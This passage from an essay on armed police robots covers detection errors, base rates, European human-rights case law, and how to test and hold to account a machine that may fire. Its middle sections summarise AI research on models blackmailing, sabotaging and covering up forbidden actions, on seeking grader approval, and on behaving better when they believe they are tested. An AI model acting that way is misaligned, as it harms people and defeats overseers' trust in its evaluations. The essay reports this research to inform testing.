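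Detection is harder in continuous video. Dumitru and Spînu warn that false alarms from single frames can make an otherwise accurate detector unusable, so their system raises an alarm only after detections in several frames. Together with additional filters, this cut false alarms for fire and smoke from 52% to 4%, but they give no such figure for weapons. In *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) found that several existing video models performed poorly at spotting guns, which are small and often partly hidden. Labelled video was scarce, so they used still photographs of guns to train their own, more accurate system.

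Hundreds of American school buildings are believed to use some kind of AI weapons detection. There appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well the commercial systems work, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through a scanner made by Evolv and later, police say, stabbed a classmate. A 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products.

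Detectors can also miss a gun because no camera has a view of it. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school's detection system, made by Omnilert, was running but gave no warning because the gun was not visible to the cameras it was using. According to WPLN, Omnilert responded to a lawsuit by pointing out that the same camera did raise an alert afterwards, when police officers drew their guns, and offered this as proof that the system worked. The alert also shows that detecting a gun is different from detecting a threat, since a robot that treated every gun as a threat might have fired at the officers who had come to help.

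False alarms can be dangerous too. A detector at a Florida middle school misidentified a clarinet as a gun and triggered a lockdown, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025). In Baltimore County, Maryland, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old after a false alarm.

The pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps on the evening of 20 October 2025. Omnilert's software sent an alert at 7.04 p.m. Safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert by 7.06, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). The principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert at 7.17 to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23. Police drew their weapons, handcuffed the boy and searched him.

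Accounts of the machine's error differ. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag had made it look like a gun. According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of the boy's hand, not the bag, had triggered the alert. The inspector general also found no bias, on the grounds that the software does not consider race or gender. The boy is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Leaving race out of the inputs does not rule this out, since a detector can still make more mistakes with dark skin or in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better check.

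The people who reviewed the image reached the right conclusion within two minutes, but a failure of communication between people then made their review ineffective. Full automation would have removed the review as well as the communication failure, and if a machine had fired at 7.04, the cancellation at 7.06 would have come too late.

### One threat in ten thousand

The Banner reports that the county's schools had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. A very accurate detector can produce figures like these if real threats are rare.

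Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 99% of real threats (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 99% of harmless people (its specificity), and that one encounter in 10,000 involves a real threat. A million encounters will then include 100 threats and 999,900 harmless people. The detector will catch 99 of the threats and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, will be right, so a machine that fired at every alarm would shoot about a hundred harmless people for each real attacker.

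In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate (the share of encounters that involve a real threat), the chance that an alarm is right is

P(threat | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

The base rate matters enormously, as the same detector shows in different settings. The base rates here are invented.

| Setting | Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
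| Scanning people in a street | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Answering calls about a suspicious person | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Facing a hostage-taker with a knife | 1 in 5 | 96% |

So the base rate is a strong argument against armed machines on patrol, but a much weaker one against a robot that police send to a known hostage-taker. But even in the kitchen, the detector would have to recognise that the man was about to kill, which school cameras are not designed to do. A detector that detected only the knife would raise an alarm for every man in this situation, including those about to give up, so its specificity would be zero.

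In a 30-day trial in the New York subway in 2024, police scanned people 2,749 times with an Evolv scanner and had 118 false positives, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They also recovered 12 knives (City & State, 2024). If every knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms found a weapon, and a knife in someone's bag does not threaten anyone's life.

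Checking twice would help if the two checks' errors were independent. In the million encounters, a second check with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100 and leave 98 true ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a clarinet that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next. A second camera at a different angle, or a person, would be more likely to catch the mistake.

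### Whether trained restraint carries over

A system trained to hold fire in every standoff its developers could collect would still encounter people and places unlike any in its training data. The closest evidence on what might happen then comes from AI companies that train language models to behave well and test them in unfamiliar situations, though none of that evidence involves weapons.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1%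 with nearly three times as much data.

However, training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It matched the best result on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

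This suggests that a police robot might learn little from thousands of standoffs labelled "hold fire" beyond how to handle those standoffs, and might learn more from explanations of why a shot was unnecessary. But those explanations would be only as good as the judgement behind them. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the model that Anthropic used to score answers, but this worked even worse than their first attempt. They think the scoring model was a poor judge of conduct in such dilemmas. A scoring model without good examples of armed standoffs could have the same weakness.

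Other results are mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on larger models. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI rather than badly behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests. Trained models still misbehave outside such experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey sees a growing need to investigate the causes.

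A model's earlier training can also change what it learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. Two manufacturers could therefore train on the same archive of standoffs and sell robots that behave differently in situations the archive doesn't cover.

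A system might also learn to satisfy its graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The choice of documents made only a small difference to whether the early version behaved honestly, but a large difference for the late version.

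Developers of a police robot might likewise have reviewers watch recordings and reward the shots they approve. The robot could then learn to shoot when the recording will make the shot look justified, for example when a hand has moved towards a pocket, whether or not the person is dangerous. That would bring back the problem with *Bubbins*, because reviewers who excuse reasonable mistakes would reward the robot for making them. Adding safety training may reduce this tendency, but Højmark and colleagues did not test whether it does. If the robot's restraint depended on expecting a review, it would be unreliable once the robot had reason to think nobody would check.

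### An archive of restraint

The most useful new data would come from encounters in which police could have fired but didn't. Several countries could pool their footage of every incident in which an officer drew a gun, starting before the officer arrived and ending with what the person did. Experts would watch each recording up to a chosen moment, estimate the danger, and say whether lethal force would be absolutely necessary and why. They would learn the outcome only afterwards.

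Researchers could then train a system on some of the police forces and test it on another with different habits. To pass, its estimates would have to match what happened when police waited, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% chance of attacking did attack. The estimates would also have to be equally well calibrated for deaf people, people in a mental health crisis and each ethnic group. Passing would be good evidence that a machine can learn how dangerous waiting is, at least where some officers wait. If the estimates were accurate only for the forces in the training data, the system would probably have learned how those forces work and whom they stop.

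Researchers could give language models the same test using written descriptions. The Korean police study measured what models recalled from manuals, which is a different skill. A better test would use pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, such as whether the man heard the warning, whether an officer or only a robot was in front of him, or whether he was Black or White. Only the first two facts can change whether a shot is lawful, so a model's answers would show whether it had learned the legal test or the habits of the people who wrote its training data.

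## Can compliance be verified before use?

Even if developers trained a robot to hold fire when it should, police would need good evidence of that before using it. Human rights law already imposes duties on a state before it gives an officer a gun. Those duties are a reasonable starting point for a machine, though some would be much harder to carry out.

### Before anyone is armed

In September 1995 Christos Makaratzis drove through a red light in central Athens and did not stop for the police. He got past a roadblock by driving on the pavement, hit several cars and injured other drivers. A growing number of officers joined the chase, some without orders. They fired revolvers, pistols and submachine guns, and hit his car at least sixteen times. Makaratzis was unarmed and survived.

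In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police officers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they needed to shoot to stop Makaratzis. It still found a violation because Greek law gave the police so little guidance. The main statute on police firearms dated from 1943, during the German occupation. The Court wrote that a state should not leave its officers "in a vacuum". It thought the lack of clear guidelines had given these officers "a greater autonomy of action" and more chances to act rashly.

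Greece replaced the statute in 2003, but its coastguard still had poor rules. Near the island of Pserimos in 2014, coastguards fired seven warning shots and then thirteen at the engine of a motorboat. They hit two Syrian passengers, one of whom later died. According to the Council of Europe's *ECtHR rules on several migration-related cases*, the Court found that the coastguards could have presumed there were passengers on board, and that Greece had not shown the force to be absolutely necessary.

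The coastguard's rules of engagement dated from 1992. They contained no instruction to avoid accidental harm to third parties and did not set out when force would be absolutely necessary, as Verfassungsblog's *Advancing Accountability* (2024) explains. A more detailed regulation from 2004 covered ricochets and missed shots, but it was unclear which text prevailed if they conflicted.

A police robot would also have two sets of rules: the regulation it was supposed to follow and the trained policy that determined what it did. Whenever they conflicted, the robot would follow the policy. The state would therefore have to publish a good regulation and show that the policy matched it. The family in the European Court of Human Rights' *Alkhatib et autres c. Grèce* (2024) also complained that the rules of engagement were confidential. A manufacturer that treated its robot's firing thresholds as a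 trade secret would invite the same complaint.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2, officers must also be trained to assess absolute necessity by more than the letter of the regulations, and to put respect for human life first.

States must also vet the people they arm. In January 2002, a drunk police reservist, in uniform and absent from his station, shot a waiter in a Skopje bar with his service gun, paralysing the man's right arm. In *Sašo Gorgiev v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the authorities could not have foreseen this. It still held the state responsible, because the state had shown it no rules to prevent the misuse of service weapons and no assessment of whether the reservist was fit to carry one. A state would be in a similar position if its robot did something nobody had predicted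 and the state had no test results to produce.

| Duty | For an officer | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | Public rules on when to use a firearm | A public specification, and evidence that the policy follows it |
| Training | Practice in assessing absolute necessity | Evidence that the policy applies the test in scenes it was not trained on |
| Vetting | A check that this person is fit to be armed | Tests of this exact version of the software on this hardware, repeated after each update |

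### A weapon or an officer

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that has joined the protocol must conduct a legal review when it develops or acquires a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article covers means and methods of warfare, so it does not require a review of weapons meant only for the police.

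No state appears to have a general legal review of police weapons that matches Article 36. The United Kingdom has a similar procedure for less-lethal weapons, in which the Home Secretary must approve a new type before police use it and a scientific committee assesses its medical effects. That procedure is designed to find out what a stun device does to a body, and a machine would also need a review of the policy that determines when it fires. California requires local politicians to approve military-grade police equipment by council vote, but this is not a legal review. The Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment 36 that states developing or buying weapons must always consider the effect on the right to life, but it did not prescribe a procedure for doing so.

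Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, asks when a machine stops being a weapon that a state reviews and becomes more like a fighter or an officer. Akkuş argues that a system that decides to use lethal force counts as a law enforcement official, and concludes that such systems cannot meet the state's duties under existing case law. But a state can treat the system as both a weapon and an official. A pistol can pass a legal review because an officer, whom the state trains and vets separately, will decide when to fire it. If one product both fires and decides when to fire, the state should apply both sets of checks.

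### Thirty thousand standoffs

The obvious way to check a policy is to run it through many standoffs and count the mistakes. If it makes none, a simple formula shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the policy wrongly kills someone in a fraction p of standoffs. The chance of no wrongful killings in n independent standoffs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. So if testers observe no wrongful killings in n trials, they can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

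To support the claim that a policy fails in at most 1 in 10,000 standoffs, testers need about 30,000 standoffs without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if it fails once. At their 2024 pace, New Zealand police would take 47 years to deploy firearms 30,000 times. Even this standard is not especially demanding, because a robot that only just met it would wrongly kill someone about once every 16 years in New Zealand, and much more often in a larger country. No court has said what rate would be acceptable or given a value for the other thresholds in the test.

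Each trial has to be a whole standoff because the software makes so many decisions during one. A robot that decides ten times a second for 20 minutes makes 12,000 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly firing, the chance that the robot would wrongly fire at least once would be about 70%. Errors in successive moments are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a low error rate per video frame is still weak evidence of safety over a whole standoff.

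A robot that never fired would also pass a test that counts only wrongful shots. Testers therefore have to count the hostages a robot fails to save as well, which requires enough standoffs in which only lethal force would save them. If one standoff in twenty is like that, testers need 600,000 standoffs to get 30,000 of that kind.

The same problem arises when testing for risks to small groups. If one standoff in a thousand involves a deaf person, 30,000 trials will include about 30 such standoffs. If the robot wrongly killed no deaf people in those 30, that would show only that it does so in fewer than 10% of such standoffs. A low overall failure rate could therefore hide a serious danger to a few people.

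### Where the trials would come from

Nobody can stage 30,000 real hostage-takings, so most of the trials would have to run in a simulator. Developers can easily make 300 versions of one scene by changing the lighting, the man's clothes or the position of the table, but these trials would not be independent, since a policy that misreads one version will probably misread others.

Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated trials. If each scene has m versions and failures within a scene have correlation ρ, n trials are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose 30,000 trials consist of 100 scenes with 300 versions each, and ρ is 0.1 (an invented figure). They are then equivalent to about 970 independent trials, which support a bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 320.

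The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the robot will meet. A simulated man moves as his programmers expect, and a steamed-up window hides his knife only if they thought to include one. Physical trials with actors are better, but actors know they won't be shot, so they may behave differently from people in real danger.

People would adapt to the machine too. Hostage-takers might learn from videos of standoffs that the robot holds fire while a man's hands are raised, and some would hide a blade in a raised hand. If developers then retrained the robot to give raised hands less weight as a sign of surrender, it would become more dangerous to people who were surrendering. The original test results would not cover the new software or the hostage-takers' new behaviour, so testers would have to start again.

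Somebody also has to decide which of the robot's answers were right. If graders mislabelled one scene in a hundred, 30,000 trials would include 300 wrong labels. A perfect robot would appear to fail 300 times, so the testers could not confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Correct labels are hard to obtain even for harmless scenes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, collected questions about what people can infer from an image or video, such as why a person stops running after a bus. They accepted 522 of 3,466 questions, requiring reviewers to agree unanimously on each answer. The reviewers rejected many of the others because the question or answer was subjective.

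Leaving out disputed scenes is sensible for a benchmark, but in a test for armed robots it would remove many of the cases most likely to end up in court. In *McCann*, the judges split ten to nine on whether the planning was adequate. It would be better to keep the disputed scenes and report them separately, with the share of graders who accepted each shot.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification avoids some of these problems because engineers prove mathematically that software has a certain property for every possible input, rather than testing it in a sample of situations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved, for example, that small neural networks designed to keep aircraft from colliding would give certain advice whenever another plane was in a particular position.

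For the kitchen robot, engineers could probably prove properties such as these:

- it never fires lethal rounds when its records show nobody else in danger;
- it reassesses the threat after every shot;
- it stops within a tenth of a second of an operator's command, provided that the hardware works.

The second would prevent the reflex firing that the Court criticised in *McCann*. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of trials.

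But each proof covers only how the controller responds to its inputs. The aircraft networks received a few numbers, including the distance and direction of the other plane, and the proofs don't cover whether those numbers were accurate. The police robot would have to work out from video whether the man was surrendering. Engineers can prove that it never fires when the variable "surrendering" is true, but not that the variable is true whenever a man surrenders, because nobody has a mathematical definition of surrender in terms of pixels. If the perception software confused the hostage with the attacker, the robot could shoot her without violating any of the proved properties.

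Proofs about perception are usually much narrower. Engineers can sometimes prove that changing each pixel of an image slightly will not change a network's answer. This protects against some kinds of interference, but if the original answer was wrong, the proof only shows that the network will also be wrong about similar images.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Recent AI models have become very good at formal proof, but they still make mistakes about what they are shown. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites computer-checked mathematics by AI, then tests 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

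The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variations. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure the five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

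On average across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A tester who ran each scene once would miss many of the second kind.

Errors of perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. So a robot that could safely wait might gain more from moving its camera than from reasoning longer.

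The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and none involved weapons, so these are not error rates for a robot in the field. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

The comparison with people is still useful because the subcategories that people found easier were often the ones that models found harder. Counting objects, for example, was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. This helps explain why a short examination reveals more about a recruit than about a machine. An examiner who hears a recruit explain the law on lethal force can safely assume that the recruit can also count the people in a room.

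Adding a second model as a check might not help much, because different models can fail in the same way. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Guo and colleagues similarly found that when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. The best model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, answered 54% of their questions correctly, compared with 93% for people. It did worst on questions about social understanding.

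Such exams also fall far short of the sample sizes that the rule of three requires. Several models answered at least one question correctly in every family, but with only 136 families, the 95% interval for that perfect score extends down to 97.3%. For the twelve strongest models, the correlation between failures in the same family was 0.09 to 0.20, so a correlation of 0.1 may be too optimistic for simulated standoffs.

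### Passing only the test

A machine can also pass a test because it behaves differently while being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A robot manufacturer would have a similar incentive to cheat, so inspectors would need access to the software as well as the robot.

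Trained systems can develop such behaviour without anyone designing it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Other work suggests that this affects how models act. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes reasoned that it was probably being tested, and it misbehaved less when it believed this than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model believing it was in a test. In 2026 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a later version of o3 sided more with whatever it believed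 its grader wanted, which suggests that training can strengthen the tendency to act as an evaluator wants.

All of these experiments used language models, and a small network that controlled a robot might have no concept of a test. Its behavior could still depend on something that differed between training and real use. For example, if the simulated hostage-takers all had unnaturally smooth faces, the network might learn to wait longer before firing on people with smooth faces. It would then get excellent test results without anyone having intended to deceive.

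Testers can reduce this risk by making tests harder to recognise. They could feed recordings of real incidents to a robot through its cameras, or run unannounced exercises during ordinary police work. If the robot fired more readily in incidents that looked real than in obvious tests, they would have reason to distrust its other results.

### A credible test programme

A serious programme would combine these methods, with an independent body in charge and the manufacturer paying. It might go roughly as follows:

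1. The state publishes the specification, the situations in which police may use the robot, and the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error.
2. Engineers prove the properties of the controller that they can, and independent specialists check the proofs.
3. The testing body keeps its scenes secret, as Kelly and colleagues do with 432 of their 544 questions. If developers fix a failure and want to try again, they get new scenes.
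4. The robot goes through each scene many times, with enough deaf people, people in a mental health crisis and members of each ethnic group to give separate error rates.
5. Actors face the robot itself, with its weapon disabled, and some of them try to provoke or trick it.
6. The robot's software then runs silently alongside officers at real incidents. It records what it would have done but cannot act.
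7. Police start with less-lethal force in a few situations. They stop if the error rate exceeds the published limit, and the testing body repeats the relevant tests after every update.

The silent trial comes closest to providing evidence from real incidents, but people at the scene would be reacting to officers, so it would not show how they behave in front of a robot. If the officers fired too, the trial, like existing police records, would not show whether the shot was necessary.

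Even if the robot passed every stage, the testers could not rule out a kind of situation that none of them had imagined, or predict how people would behave after a year of living with the machines. They also could not certify the operation in advance, because its planning and control depend on the commander who sends the robot, the intelligence that day and what else police could have tried.

A government could reply that nobody demands such proof for police officers. In *Makaratzis*, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that the duty to protect life must not impose an impossible burden on the authorities, given how unpredictable people are. But the court was discussing police who had to react to an unplanned chase. A state considering whether to buy armed robots can postpone the decision until the evidence improves.

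The evidence could become good enough for some uses well before others. A robot that carries only spray and confronts one man in an otherwise empty building is comparatively easy to test, because a mistake would rarely kill and the robot could usually wait. Deciding when to shoot a hostage-taker is close to the hardest case. Lethal errors must be extremely rare, testers can seldom observe such situations, and the robot must judge a person's intentions from video in the time it takes to move a knife.

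## Who answers when the machine is wrong?

However well police test an armed robot, it may still kill someone who posed no threat. When an officer makes that mistake, a court applying Article 2 asks what the officer believed. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), about a shooting on a London underground train.

### The wrong man at Stockwell

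On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 other people on London's transport network. Two weeks later, four more bombers attempted another attack and failed. Police traced one of them, Hussain Osman, to a flat at 21 Scotia Road. The police commander planned to watch the building, follow anyone who came out and stop them once it was safe, which required a specialist firearms team nearby. Surveillance officers were in position by 6.04 a.m. on 22 July, but the firearms team did not arrive until after 9.30.

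Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian, lived at number 17, which shared a front door with number 21. When he left for work at 9.33, an officer in the surveillance van suggested that "it would be worth someone else having a look". The firearms team had not arrived to stop him, so surveillance officers followed him onto a bus. They described him as "a good possible likeness" to the suspect, Osman, and then, by 9.46, as "not identical". At 9.59 someone asked them how sure they were, as a percentage, that he was the suspect. They said they could not give a percentage but thought he was.

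Their log called de Menezes an unidentified male throughout. The control room nevertheless seems to have believed they had identified him as Osman, and the leader of the firearms team remembered hearing over the radio that it was "definitely our man". De Menezes walked calmly into Stockwell station at 10.03, wearing a thin denim jacket and carrying nothing. Three minutes later the firearms officers followed him onto the platform. He had sat down on a train and stood up as they arrived. Police pushed him back into his seat and held him there, and two firearms officers shot him several times in the head.

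Prosecutors charged no individual officer over the death of Jean Charles de Menezes. His cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about that decision, so the judges were reviewing the investigation and not the killing itself. By thirteen votes to four, they found no violation, according to the court's press release *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016).

### How the honest belief rule works

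Armani Da Silva argued that the authorities could not properly judge the shooting, because English law did not let them ask whether the officers' honest belief was also reasonable. The coroner had said that under English law "the defence can still run" even if the mistake was unreasonable. The Court compared the English rule with its own in four steps, in paragraphs 245 to 248.

1. Judges take the standpoint of the person who used force, as they did in *Bubbins*, so the "good reasons" for a belief are the reasons as that person saw them at the time.
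2. Reasonableness is not a separate requirement. It helps judges decide whether the person really held the belief.
3. The Court had never accepted that someone acting in self-defence honestly believed force was necessary and then found a violation because the belief lacked good reasons. It had found violations only when it doubted the person's honesty or when the force was wholly disproportionate.
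4. The main question is therefore whether the belief was honest and genuine. If the person had no good reasons even from their own point of view, the Court would probably not accept that they held it.

The Court concluded that the English rule was not significantly different. Judges must still decide whether the amount of force was absolutely necessary, but they do so based on what the officer believed. The phrase "for good reasons" therefore protects victims less than it appears to. The Court reasoned that a stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on the state and its officers, and might lead to deaths.

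### The wrong man in Brăila

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pârvu v. Romania* (2022) also began with a mistaken identification, but the state lost. In September 2009 Romanian police were looking for a fugitive wanted in Italy for murder and robbery. They watched a parked car belonging to a man they linked to the fugitive's gang. When Sorin Pârvu drove it away with the owner beside him, they thought he was the fugitive.

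Two unmarked vehicles boxed the car in at a red light, and armed men in civilian clothes jumped out. According to the owner, Pârvu took them for a gang and tried to escape by reversing. The officer leading the operation opened a rear door and shot him in the head.

Romania argued that the officer had cocked his pistol in self-defence and then fired it by accident when the car door hit his elbow. The Court was not convinced by either claim. The car had stopped by the time of the shot, and the officers supposedly in danger had already avoided it. The state must also show that lethal force was absolutely necessary, and the investigation had left basic facts unsettled. A government can therefore lose the benefit of the honest belief rule if its investigation is poor.

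The judges treated the misidentification as a failure of planning and control. One local officer had relied on the man's size and shape, seen from 50 or 60 metres away through a camera without a zoom lens. Another did not know the fugitive very well. The Court called the error "an important factor engaging the responsibility of the authorities" and found no sign that the planners had taken precautions against killing an innocent person by mistake.

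### Whose belief would count?

No court has applied the honest belief rule to software, which the law does not recognise as having beliefs. A judge could treat the machine's estimate as a substitute for belief. If the kitchen robot calculated a 95% chance that the man was about to cut the hostage's throat, that figure would count as its belief and the sensor record as its point of view.

Judging a machine's decision only by honesty would excuse almost any mistake. Under that test, an officer's bad reasons matter only because they suggest that the officer is lying. A machine that accurately records its estimate would pass however poor the estimate was, so reasonableness would no longer matter. For example, if a detector recorded a 99% probability that a clarinet was a rifle, there would be a complete defence for using force.

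Designers would also gain by making their systems overconfident. Suppose a robot faces 100 similar people, 60 of whom are about to attack, and courts excuse any shot fired when the system estimates the chance of attack at 90% or more (the numbers are invented). A well-calibrated system would estimate 60% for each person and hold fire. An overconfident system that estimated 95% would shoot all 100, and the courts would excuse the 40 mistaken shootings.

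A court could prevent this by requiring proof that the estimates were accurate, but that would be an objective standard. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission asked the Court to adopt one in *Armani Da Silva*, and the Court declined. Its reasons apply poorly to machines, though, because they concern a person reacting in the heat of the moment.

Alternatively, the belief could belong to the commander who sent the robot. The Stockwell case gives this some support, because the officers who shot de Menezes had not identified him themselves and were relying on what colleagues had told them. But they did believe something about the man in front of them. A commander who switches on an autonomous robot and waits outside believes only that the robot is reliable. That belief is about a product, and the commander may have formed it before the hostage-taker picked up the knife.

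If an honest belief were enough, ignorance would help the state. A commander who had read about the robot's failures with deaf people would find it harder to claim such a belief than one who had read only the sales brochure. Manufacturers would then have a reason to keep bad results out of the manual, and a victim's family could find that everyone involved had sincerely trusted the machine.

The commander's belief matters more directly when the robot needs permission to fire, because a person then decides and the ordinary rule applies to that person. But an on-screen label showing high confidence could mislead an operator, just as "definitely our man" misled the firearms team.

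The remaining option is to drop the excuse of mistaken belief, so that the state violates the right to life whenever its machine kills someone who posed no threat. Article 2 requires force to be absolutely necessary and does not mention belief. Judges added the excuse to avoid burdening officers unfairly, but here the state has chosen to use a machine instead of an officer. The victim's family would have a much simpler case, and designers could not defend an error by citing the software's confidence level.

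This rule would need a limit. After a shooting, nobody can observe whether the man would otherwise have attacked. If the state had to prove that he would have, it would lose nearly every case, including those in which the robot was right. The rule works better for mistakes investigators can check, such as shooting the wrong person or mistaking a toy for a gun.

Holding the state responsible for a robot's mistake would still be hard on the state in some cases. A man might hold a perfect replica gun to a hostage's head and threaten to fire. An officer who shot him would probably be excused, as in *Bubbins*, but the state would be in breach if a robot fired the same shot. Police might then send officers even where robots would make fewer mistakes. That drawback seems bearable, because a finding against the state is not a criminal conviction. The government has to pay any compensation awarded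 and take steps to prevent similar violations, and one software correction can reach every robot in the fleet.

### Why machine errors belong under planning

In most cases, it would be better to judge a machine's error as a failure of planning and control, which is where the court found the violation in *McCann*. No court has ruled on whether a machine's error should be treated this way.

*Pârvu* is the best precedent for holding planners responsible when a machine is wrong. The Court faulted the people who prepared the operation for an unsuitable camera and a weak identification, which are close human equivalents of a poor sensor and a false match. In a case about a robot, a judge could similarly ask who chose the firing threshold, what the tests had shown, whether the commander knew about the system's weaknesses, and what precautions police took in case it was wrong. The judge could answer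 these questions without deciding whether software has beliefs. Designers would benefit from reporting uncertainty honestly, because concealing it would be evidence of bad planning.

The state's duties include adequate rules, training and vetting before any operation begins. A government could object that planning means preparing a particular operation, and that choices an engineer made three years earlier at a company abroad are too remote to count. But it would be strange if police could escape those duties by buying a machine's judgement instead of training officers to use their own.

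The case is harder if the state prepared well and the robot still killed a harmless person. A court would find no planning failure, so it would have to decide whether to extend the excuse to the machine. It should refuse, at least where investigators can check the mistake. Otherwise nobody would answer for an unnecessary death that no human had even believed to be necessary.

### The duty to investigate

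Article 2 also requires an effective investigation when state agents use lethal force. In *Armani Da Silva*, the European Court of Human Rights summarised the requirements. The investigators must be independent of those involved and work promptly. They must analyse all the relevant evidence thoroughly and impartially, give the family enough access and allow public scrutiny. The investigation must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified and of identifying and, if appropriate, punishing those responsible, but it does not have to end in punishment.

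The Stockwell inquiry took nearly 890 witness statements, yet a prosecutor complained of "an almost complete absence of any worthwhile contemporaneous records". A machine could fill some of those gaps.

| Problem at Stockwell | What a robot's records could add | What they would still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the briefings to the firearms team | Every instruction and setting that operators entered, with the time | What people said to each other away from the system |
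| The platform tapes were blank because of a damaged cable | The robot's own video and sound | Anything its sensors missed or failed to record |
| Someone may have changed a log entry by adding the word "NOT" | Entries that nobody could alter without leaving a trace | Whether the original entry was accurate |
| The two officers who fired wrote their statements together the next day | The estimates and thresholds at the moment of firing | Why the network produced those estimates |

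At Stockwell, two experts could not agree on whether anyone had altered the disputed log entry. A simple technique from computing can make such changes detectable. Each new record carries a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's code: c_i = H(r_i, c_{i−1}), where r_i is the record and H is a function that gives a completely different code if even one letter changes. If an independent body receives the latest code every few seconds, nobody can later insert "NOT" into a record without causing a mismatch.

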